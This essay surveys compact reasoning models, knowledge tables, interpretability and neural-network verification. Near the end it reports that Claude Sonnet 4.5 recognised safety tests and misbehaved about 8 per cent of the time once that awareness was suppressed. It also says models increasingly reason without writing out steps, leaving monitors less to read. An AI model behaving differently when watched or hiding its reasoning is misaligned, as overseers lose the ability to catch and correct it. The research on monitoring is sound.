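Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to lookup saving layers. Earlier researchers had traced how a language model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model represents "Wales" as the country in its first layers, as a royal title by the fourth and fifth, and as Diana only in the sixth. A table can supply the representation of Diana as soon as the phrase ends, leaving more layers for other work. When Cheng and colleagues compared the two models' internal numbers, the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary one. They call this an increase in "effective depth".

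This comparison shows that the model recognises familiar phrases earlier, but it doesn't show that the later layers are then used for reasoning. The models had also received only basic training. A model that has learned to write out long chains of reasoning can get more steps that way, so it may gain less from a few spare layers. Still, *Lngram* (2026) gives the same explanation for the improved reasoning of a related design. The tables also raised accuracy at finding several facts hidden in a long text from 84.2 to 97.0 per cent, even when the two models were equally good at predicting ordinary text.

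Switching off the tables after training shows what the model stores in them. Its scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their original level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 per cent. Cheng and colleagues report only these two extremes because the network was trained to use the tables, and removing them suddenly disrupts tasks that mix several abilities.

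There is also a limit to how much a table can take over. In smaller models, predictions were best when the tables held 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive weights (those a given token doesn't use). Above that share, losing experts hurt predictions more than the larger tables helped. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a table can't replace computation that depends on the context.

These results support the claim about speed more than the claim about facts. An ordinary network can already identify who "Princess of Wales" refers to, and storing the result saves it several layers of computation. Developers have adopted the idea quickly. *NGM* (2026) lists several models with similar tables, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

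The tables can be partly compressed. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) reports that letting phrases share components improved results more than adding more separate tables, which helped little. *FactorEngram* (2026) builds its entries from a shared dictionary and performs better overall than the original design.

### Small networks that run many times

A network can also do more computation with the same weights by using them repeatedly. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models, which pass the text through the same stack of layers four times. On most tests, the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion.

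To find out why, they first repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies. Models stored about two bits per weight with or without loops. Then they tested nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, using numbers that wrap around at 23. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

| Network | Different layers | Layers run | Correct on the longest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
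| Ordinary, small | 2 | 2 | 7.5% |
| Looped | 2 | 12 | 78.0% |
| Ordinary, large | 12 | 12 | 34.8% |

The looped network beat an ordinary one that did the same amount of computation with six times as many different layers. Looping therefore improved the network's use of a few stored rules without making room for more facts, the kind of improvement a cognitive core would need.

Reusing the same weights over several passes saves memory but not time. Four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, which is more than the 8-billion-weight model needs. Using more passes than in training makes results worse. On olympiad problems in mathematics and science, the larger Ouro reasoning model scored 76 per cent with four passes and 39 per cent with eight.

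*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a much smaller model, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and seven million weights. It stores the puzzle, its current answer and a set of internal notes as lists of numbers. It revises the notes six times and then revises the answer. Three rounds of this make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps per puzzle.

Its best-known results are on ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees two or three pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The tiny model solved 44.6 per cent of the first version and 7.8 per cent of the harder second version. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, solved 15.8 and 1.3 per cent. A system built on the model Grok 4, however, reached 79.6 and 29.4 per cent. According to *ARC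 Prize 2025* (2026), the work won first prize for papers in the 2025 competition.

The model was trained only on puzzles of this type, each in about 1,000 versions with different colours, rotations or positions. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku and for mazes. The design that did best on Sudoku solved 87.4 per cent of those puzzles but none of the mazes.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a released copy of the Tiny Recursive Model. It solved 40 per cent of the puzzles when it voted over 1,000 versions of each, and 29 per cent when it answered once. With voting, the first pass alone reached 38 per cent, so the repeated passes added little. When the researchers replaced each puzzle's identifying label with a wrong one, the model solved none of the puzzles.

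The labels matter because each one points to a list of 512 learned numbers. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes the model as seven million weights "plus task embeddings", which are these lists. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives every version of every puzzle its own list. The first ARC-AGI collection and some related puzzles total 960 puzzles with 1,000 versions each, so their lists contain about 490 million numbers, seventy times as many as the network. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each list may act as a small stored program that the network runs as an interpreter. If so, the model is a compact reasoner with a large external memory, and it needs more training before it can attempt a puzzle that has no list yet.

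### How fast the necessary size is falling

Longer written reasoning can replace some of a model's size. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that a small model given extra computation at answering time could beat one 14 times larger on mathematics problems, with total computation held equal. This worked on problems that the small model already solved some of the time, but the larger model was better on the hardest ones. Extra computation also has diminishing returns. The smaller Ouro model scored 41 per cent on exam questions with one pass, 60 per cent with two, and 67 per cent with either three or four.

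Better training also reduces the model size needed. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's density as the number of weights a reference series of models would need to match its score, divided by the number it has. Li cites a doubling of density every three and a half months, at which rate the size needed for a given score would fall about elevenfold each year. Tsinghua University, whose researchers proposed the law, attributes the increase to better designs, training methods and data.

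The number of weights needed for a given level of performance is clearly falling, though probably more slowly than the law predicts. In Li's own example, a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023. That is a tenfold reduction in three years, while the law predicts more than a thousandfold. Goedecke notes that a Gemma model with about 3 billion weights scores roughly 65 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, while GPT-3, which is 58 times larger, scored 44 per cent.

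Li also estimated how fast published scores have risen for open models of a fixed size.

| Test | Gain per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 1.99 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.82 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.58 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.03 |

Small models have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, because density counts weights but not the computation spent on each answer. Some of the gain also depends on large models. Goedecke points out that a small model can learn from the probabilities a large one gives to every possible next token, which carry far more information than the actual next token alone. A compact model trained this way shows that a small network can do the task, but not that training could have produced such a network without a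 large model.

Developers still make their most capable models very large. In a comparison that runs to mid-2026, Li estimates that several of the leading closed models have more weights than the largest open model, which has 1.6 trillion. These estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

### Know-how that is hard to look up

Goedecke doubts that a model can reason without a large store of background knowledge. People learn techniques from concrete examples, and a model that loses the examples may lose the techniques too. Larger models also seem to form broader concepts, which good reasoning may need. A small model may have a pattern of activity for "dog", while a large one also has patterns for "animal" and "pet".

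A puzzle about whole numbers shows why such knowledge may be hard to retrieve. The task is to prove that among any 51 different numbers from 1 to 100, one must divide another. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Any encyclopedia of mathematics includes this principle, but the puzzle doesn't mention pigeons or holes, so a search for similar text will mostly find pages about division.

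The difficult step is to write each number as an odd number multiplied by a power of two. There are only 50 odd numbers below 100, so two of the 51 chosen numbers must share an odd part, and the smaller of those two divides the larger. A solver has no reason to search for the pigeonhole principle until it thinks of this step, and by then it hardly needs to look anything up.

A compact reasoner could try every method in its library, but this would be slow. In the earlier example of Solomonoff's library, which has half a million methods, a hint that narrows the choice to ten makes the search 50,000 times shorter. An experienced mathematician gets such hints by recognising the type of problem. The objection is that this ability may itself take up a lot of storage.

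Retrieval can also depend on what the network has worked out so far, rather than on wording. Memory layers and *Lngram* allow this because they compute their keys from the network's internal numbers. They also return numbers that feed directly into the calculation, which may convey know-how better than sentences do. The Tiny Recursive Model's labels seem to work like this, but the researchers supply the right label for each puzzle, and choosing one for an unfamiliar problem could be most of the difficulty.

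The experiments so far don't settle the matter. In Pouransari and colleagues' comparison, learned memories raised the largest model's score on specific knowledge to 52.4 per cent, against 49.2 with retrieved Wikipedia passages. This could be because some useful knowledge can't be retrieved as text, but a poor retriever would have the same effect. None of these studies gave a small model and a large one the same library and compared them on problems whose wording gives no clue to the method, which would be a better test.

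### Less storage, or storage in a different place?

Moving knowledge out of the reasoning network has mostly changed where it is stored without reducing the total number of weights. The Engram model had exactly as many weights as the ordinary model it was compared with. Apple's 160-million-weight model with memories nearly matched an ordinary model with 410 million weights. It used less than half as many weights for each question, but stored almost twelve times as many in total.

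Facts can take more space as text than in a network. The billion facts in the earlier example take about 20 gigabytes in a network, but 60 gigabytes as 60-character sentences. A compact database would reduce the total, but only for facts that fit its columns.

Storing knowledge separately mainly reduces the need for fast memory. The choice of rows in Engram's table depends only on the tokens, so the computer can identify the rows it needs before the network starts and fetch them from cheaper, slower memory while the first layer runs. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion weights to a model with 8 billion, and the model produced text 2.8 per cent more slowly. Apple's largest model took 1,070 milliseconds to produce 40 tokens with its memory bank in ordinary memory, and 1,017 milliseconds without a memory bank.

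Many small models can also share one store. If a thousand phones each held a 20-gigabyte network containing the billion facts, they would use 20 terabytes in total. With a one-gigabyte core on each phone and a single 60-gigabyte library on a server, the total falls to about one terabyte. This works only if the phones can reach the server and the core can identify what to retrieve.

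## Does a large store of knowledge make a model harder to understand?

When a phone fetches facts from a library on a server, anyone with access can read the library, but nobody can read a network's weights that way. One explanation is that the networks are too large. According to the argument for large, opaque models, people understand an object through a description much shorter than the object, so a model with no shorter equivalent will stay opaque.

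Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, use two board games to argue that a large store of knowledge makes a model harder to understand. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go, despite long effort. Any short list of rules for Go omits many others that would greatly improve play. Programs that play Go well are neural networks, and the code that trains one fits on a few computer screens. Lillicrap and Kording say they understand that code, but neither they nor anyone they know feels they grasp how the trained network chooses a move.

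Lillicrap and Kording expect more general systems to be harder to describe. People recognise about 30,000 categories of objects and know many odd facts about each. They know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Brain cells, however, may all be different, and their connections can reflect events from years ago. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that learning may be far easier to understand than what it produces, and that neuroscientists should concentrate on how learning works.

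They say that no compact description of such networks is known, and that someone may find one or prove that none exists. A page of rules defines Go, as it does chess, so only fast play seems to lack a short description. One of their figures also suggests that length is not the main obstacle. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, the large photograph collection, below about 100,000 weights, and that people still could not understand the compressed networks. At four bytes each, 100,000 weights take up 400 kilobytes, about as much as a novel of 70,000 words.

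### A large object that people can read

A dictionary has no short description, because knowing one word's meaning seldom reveals another's. Hardly anyone could keep a whole dictionary in mind, but a reader can look up any word, understand its entry without reading the others, and correct that entry without changing the rest. An editor can also check every page to confirm that a particular word is absent.

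The work of reading a text grows only in proportion to its length. One person would need about 1,300 years to read a terabyte of plain text without a break, but a thousand readers could split it and finish in about fifteen months. Compressing the file would make the dictionary shorter but harder to read.

So a large store is not necessarily unreadable. It depends on whether people can find the entries and read them one at a time.

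### Many features in few neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network detects and uses, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Large models seem to have far more features than neurons, so they probably can't be read like a dictionary, with one neuron for each feature. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a study that identified about 12 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The researchers who did that study thought their count was probably still "orders of magnitude short" of the total.

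Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a pattern across many neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and each feature has its own random pattern of 1,000 values, each +1 or −1. The network turns a feature on by adding its pattern to the layer's values. To check whether a feature is on, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching +1 or −1, adds up the results and divides by 1,000 to get a score. A feature that is on adds 1 to its own score but changes any other feature's score by only about 0.03, up or down, because the positive and negative products nearly cancel.

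If the layer has 10,000 features and ten are on, the interference in each score is typically about 0.1. The ten still score close to 1 and the others close to 0, so the network can easily separate them. With 500 features on, the interference would be about 0.7 and the scores would be nearly useless. Superposition therefore works only if few features are on at any time, which seems to be true of large models.

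Every neuron in this example takes part in all 10,000 features, so a person can learn almost nothing from the value of a single neuron. Trained networks are less mixed than this random example, but many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### What superposition saves

Adler and Shavit ask how many neurons a network needs to compute with features packed this way. In one of their problems, each new feature must turn on when two particular earlier features are both on, as a feature for the basketball player Michael Jordan might depend on "Michael" and "Jordan". They proved that computing m such features takes at least about √(m log m) neurons, and they designed a network that does it with about √m × log m. Representing the features without computing them can take as few as log m. For a million features, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, representing them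 can take as few as 20 neurons, while computing them takes at least about 4,500 and can be done with about 20,000.

| Task | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Representing the features | 20 |
| Computing them, proven minimum | 4,500 |
| Computing them, Adler and Shavit's design | 20,000 |
| Computing them with one neuron per feature | 1,000,000 |

*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the gap between representing and computing as a sign that models are likely to face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible.

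Superposition saves far less on weights than on neurons. Adler and Shavit proved that a network computing m features needs at least about m log m bits of weights, or 20 million bits for a million features. A readable list naming the two earlier features behind each new one would take about 40 million bits, or five megabytes. Such a list therefore need not be much longer than the weights, and the network is hard to read because it uses few neurons.

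The proof counts possibilities, much as Shannon did with circuits. For example, a layer that can rearrange m features into any order needs different weights for each order. There are m! orders, so telling them apart takes about m log m bits. This bound applies to a layer that must be able to produce every order, but some individual orders have much shorter descriptions. One line of code can describe moving each feature along by one place. The bound therefore doesn't show that the connections in a real model lack a shorter description.

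### An attempt to trace a fact

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to work out how a language model looks up a fact. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, completes sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. A list of the athletes' sports, without their names, would take up about 300 bytes.

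The researchers found the general route from an athlete's name to the sport quite easily. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another, first brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Five blocks of neurons then turn the combined name into a set of numbers from which a simple weighted sum gives the sport. Later layers copy the sport to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed nearly everything except the five blocks, they still got the sport right for 86 per cent of a selected set of athletes.

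The researchers could not explain what happens inside the blocks, and gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. They found that the blocks depend on intermediate results from one another, which counted against the idea that individual neurons recognise a first name and surname together in a single step. They also found that the sport became steadily easier to read from one block to the next. It should have been impossible to read from the early blocks if the first few only turned each name into an arbitrary code for the later ones to look up. The researchers also trained tiny networks to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers, and these were no easier to interpret.

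The researchers think the difficulty lies in the task. A network that adds numbers by rotation has to represent the rotations somewhere, so a researcher can look for them. But knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so there may be no meaningful step between a name and a sport. A network could use one neuron per athlete, which would be easy to read, but this would waste neurons and nothing in training favors it. The evidence is limited because the researchers studied only 1,500 facts, and the five blocks have about 50,000 neurons that also store many other facts.

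They suggested treating the blocks as a black box whose inputs and outputs people can understand. Someone who wants to know which sport the model associates with a name can try the name. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a computer could test all 2.5 billion names made of two tokens. But there are 125 trillion names made of three, and many facts depend on longer phrases. So people can look up any entry they think of, but they can't go through the whole store.

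### How much researchers can explain

Researchers most often undo superposition with dictionary learning. They train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a very large list. They then use an attribution graph to trace how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the answer. Anthropic used this method to find the two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59.

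Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that attribution graphs don't fully explain how attention selects tokens. The connections between features across prompts are also so noisy that researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. An earlier method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to account for a model's behaviour. The rewritten values also don't quite match the originals, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this error is significant and "shows no signs of going away".

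Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training networks that are easier to understand. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, looked for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

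In one task, a model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It does this with a circuit of nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error that nobody has seen is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation of what a network's neurons do.

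However, the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

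### Reading a network one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether people could interpret a network's weights one by one. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a collection of text the network's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, matters near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

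Each rule was tested by removing the weight at every position except those where the rule said it mattered. If the rule is right, keeping the weight at those positions should restore most of the model's accuracy, and keeping it only at the other positions should restore very little. The rule had to pass on text that the language model had not seen, and rules that applied to more than half of all positions did not count.

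| Model | Share of weights that are not zero | Of those, share with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | about 1% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | about 2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, same design and stories | nearly all | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | nearly all | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same design, but training forced most weights to zero in only one of them, so comparing them gives good evidence that the arrangement of weights affects how readable they are. Even in the best model, though, most of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, and the test is fairly generous because a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it does. But a better rule-writer might explain more weights, and some features of an ordinary network might be easy to describe even if none of its individual weights are.

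### A network of 432 weights

A network can also be hard to understand when it stores no knowledge. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The networks ARC has studied most take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest, which an ordinary program can do in a few lines.

Under ARC's strict definition, an explanation must estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running the network on examples. ARC then counts the remaining bits of unexplained coincidence, including those that had to be checked as part of the explanation. It considers the network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits that training used to select the weights.

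The smallest network ARC describes in detail has ten weights and handles lists of two numbers. ARC's researchers calculated that it should be wrong on about one list in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Their explanation required 40 bits' worth of checks: 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for which of two quantities was larger in each of four cases, and 22 for confirming that two pairs of quantities matched to within one part in about 2,000. Training plausibly had to supply those 40 bits, so ARC counts this network as understood. It more or less understands another network with 32 weights.

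The next network ARC studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, and gets 95.3 per cent of lists of ten numbers right. The researchers explained five of the neurons. Several of these track the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number, which is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not use its partial explanation to estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as by testing it on random lists.

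At four bytes per weight, this network takes up less than two kilobytes and holds no facts about the world, so a large store of knowledge can't be what makes it hard to understand. ARC's standard is much stricter than the one most researchers use. Still, a compact reasoning core produced by ordinary training might be almost as hard to explain fully as a larger network, even if all its facts were stored in a separate library.

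### Whether to seek a complete account

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against trying to explain whole models from their parts. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could hold in mind would have to be about a paragraph long. If such a paragraph existed, they suggest, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

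Chess tablebases are a counterexample to that last step, because the rules of chess explain every entry, but a program using only the rules can't produce the answers as quickly. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger for tasks that have no known rules. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

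They also object that a short explanation leaves out unusual cases, where a model is most likely to be dangerous. They think the field has a poor record. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that a network supposedly relies on, but a 2020 paper found that the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but their explanation fit the model's behavior less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

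Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from broad patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. Researchers can, for example, find a pattern associated with honesty and strengthen it. This approach may well be more useful in practice, but their objection about unusual cases still applies, because a single pattern for honesty also summarises a very large number of situations.

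Neel Nanda, who worked on the clock-face account of modular addition, leads DeepMind's interpretability team. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says his team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to answering specific questions that it can test on current models.

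The team's main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers found that the model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. They compared its internal values on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising a test, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent, and the true rate could be higher because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers didn't need to know how the model detects tests or where it stores the examples it learned from.

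Nanda's team still considers full reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. ARC is more ambitious, and argues that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding small ones. In its view, researchers must be able to explain a network with a few hundred weights before they can completely explain a language model.

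Whether a partial or a complete account of a model is better depends on the question. To find out whether a model behaves differently during tests, researchers can look for one pattern and see what happens when they remove it. To establish that no input would make the model help with an attack, they would have to rule out everything they haven't thought of. A partial account can reveal a problem but can't show that there are no others. A complete account might, but it would have to cover rare cases as well as common ones.

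### When a model doesn't write out its working

People can also learn about a model's reasoning by reading what it writes before it answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, so they can stop the model under review before it causes harm.

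Amortisation could leave these reviewers with less to read. A chess program that searches can print out the lines of play it considered. DeepMind's network, trained to imitate Stockfish's evaluations, gives only its own evaluations, because training has replaced the search. Similarly, a language model no longer has to write out a page of working once it learns to do the same work internally.

Language models do seem to be moving in this direction. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The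 hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take those students about six minutes.

This is what we would expect if models were storing more results and methods in their weights. But newer models may also do more computation per token or use their layers more efficiently, and we can't tell from the trend alone which explanation is right. Looped networks such as the Ouro models, for example, reuse the same weights to do more computation without writing it out. A compact model that worked this way could store very little knowledge and still leave no written reasoning for a reviewer to read.

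## Can a model with a large store of knowledge be verified?

A reviewer who can't follow how a model reached an answer may still be able to establish that the answer is right. Verifying a system means showing that it meets a stated requirement, and the difficulty depends on what the requirement covers. For example, a program that warns aircraft about possible collisions might be required never to report that the way is clear when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. That requirement covers the whole program, and one exception among billions of situations would violate it. A requirement that the program give the best advice in 99.9 per cent of encounters covers average performance and allows for some mistakes. A requirement that the left turn it has just advised be safe covers a single output, and someone might confirm that it is met without knowing anything else about the program.

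### A table and a network for the same task

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system of this kind for drones. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation beforehand and stored the results in a table. The options are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table covers a grid of seven quantities, such as the distance between the aircraft and their speeds, and holds a score for each option at every grid point (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid left 120 million points with 600 million scores, or just over two gigabytes, which was still too much for the older computers certified for use in aircraft. Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to imitate the table. It did better than the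 table on most measures in simulated encounters, partly because its scores change smoothly between grid points.

But the table is much easier to check. For a situation between grid points, the system uses the scores of the nearest point, so a program can check a rule about the advice for every possible situation by reading all the relevant entries. An ordinary computer can read 600 million numbers in a few seconds. The network has no such entries and accepts any combination of measurements, however finely specified, so testing a finite sample could miss a combination that breaks the rule.

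In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe a program that covers all the combinations of inputs at once. They applied it to a later version of ACAS Xu, which divides the work among 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (on) or zero if it is not (off). Once the on and off neurons are fixed, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly determine whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 neurons can be on or off in about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex therefore leaves most neurons undecided while it searches for an input that breaks the rule, and considers the on and off cases separately only for neurons whose values it repeatedly has to correct. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons this way, the limits on the remaining values often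 determined whether each of the others was on or off.

Reluplex took about eleven hours to prove that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. It took four and a half days to prove a rule about distant, slow aircraft for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. For another rule, it found a situation in which a network's output contradicted the table the network was supposed to imitate.

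So a version about a thousand times smaller was far harder to verify. The long description was the useful one here, although the argument for large, opaque models assumes that people prove things about an object using a short description. Each answer from the table depends on one entry, while nearly every weight in a network can affect every answer. The table's advantage is limited to tasks with few inputs. With twenty inputs instead of seven and the same spacing, the grid would need about 10²³ points.

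### Why exact checking is hard

Katz and colleagues report that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. This means that it is as hard in general as 3-SAT, the puzzle of switches and rules described earlier. We can see why by turning a puzzle into a network. Each switch becomes an input, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Each rule becomes a neuron. For the rule that switch 1 must be on, switch 2 off or switch 3 on, the neuron calculates

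1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃

and outputs zero if the result is negative. It therefore outputs 1 if the setting breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts all these outputs from 1, so its final output is 1 only if the setting obeys every rule. A few more neurons detect inputs between 0 and 1, so that the check can exclude them. Asking whether the output can ever reach 1 is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly checked every network would quickly solve every such puzzle, which would prove that P = NP. The 3-SAT algorithms found in 2026 are no help at practical sizes.

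A network built this way may have only a few hundred neurons. It stores no facts about the world, and we know exactly what each neuron does, yet it can still be hard to verify. So a compact reasoner could be hard to verify even if people fully understood it. However, NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and many real networks are easier to verify.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks used in an annual contest between verification programs.

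| Network | Weights | What the verifiers had to check |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about the advice for whole ranges of encounters |
| Two small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | That slight changes to a given image don't change the answer |
| Image classifiers for 100 or 200 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, with changes to between one pixel and all of them |

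The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main contest within the time limits, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It is much faster than Reluplex partly because it calculates bounds on each layer's values and splits the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. Widening one classifier raised the share of images that the verifier α,β-CROWN couldn't settle within 1,000 seconds each from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent. Widening another, which had been trained to withstand larger changes to the images, made no difference. One set of problems in a verification contest came from a program that rewrites networks to make them harder to verify without changing their outputs. The original and rewritten networks contain the same knowledge, so the added difficulty must come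 from how their weights are arranged.

The largest open language model in Li's study has more than ten thousand times as many weights as VGG16. Most of the contest's image problems also concern small changes to one picture, a far weaker requirement than a rule about everything a model might do. In the contest's problems about chatbots, a language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers check only a separate network of about 4,000 weights that classifies those numbers. The proofs don't cover the language model, which holds nearly all the stored knowledge.

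### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A proof about average performance can allow for some mistakes by the model, so it may be able to skip details that a proof about every input would need. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of lists.

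The simplest proof runs a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) lists, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out how the models do the task. A model's attention to a number increases about 3.4-fold for each step up in value, and the model copies the numbers it attends to into its output. Given 17, 40, 41 and 5, it gives about 77 per cent of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so it outputs 41.

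One shortcut uses the way attention combines numbers. If a model is right about every list made up of 41, 5 and copies of 17, and every list made up of 41, 5 and copies of 40, it must also be right about the original list. The proof then only has to consider combinations of three numbers. Even shorter proofs replace the attention calculation with the general rule that larger numbers get more attention, but they must assume the worst case for whatever the rule leaves out.

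| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combine three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combine two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from deviations | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ by one trick. If a proof calculates the worst case for two parts of the model separately, the two worst cases may use different values for the same number. Calculating one part's average first, and using the worst case only for deviations from it, doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation.

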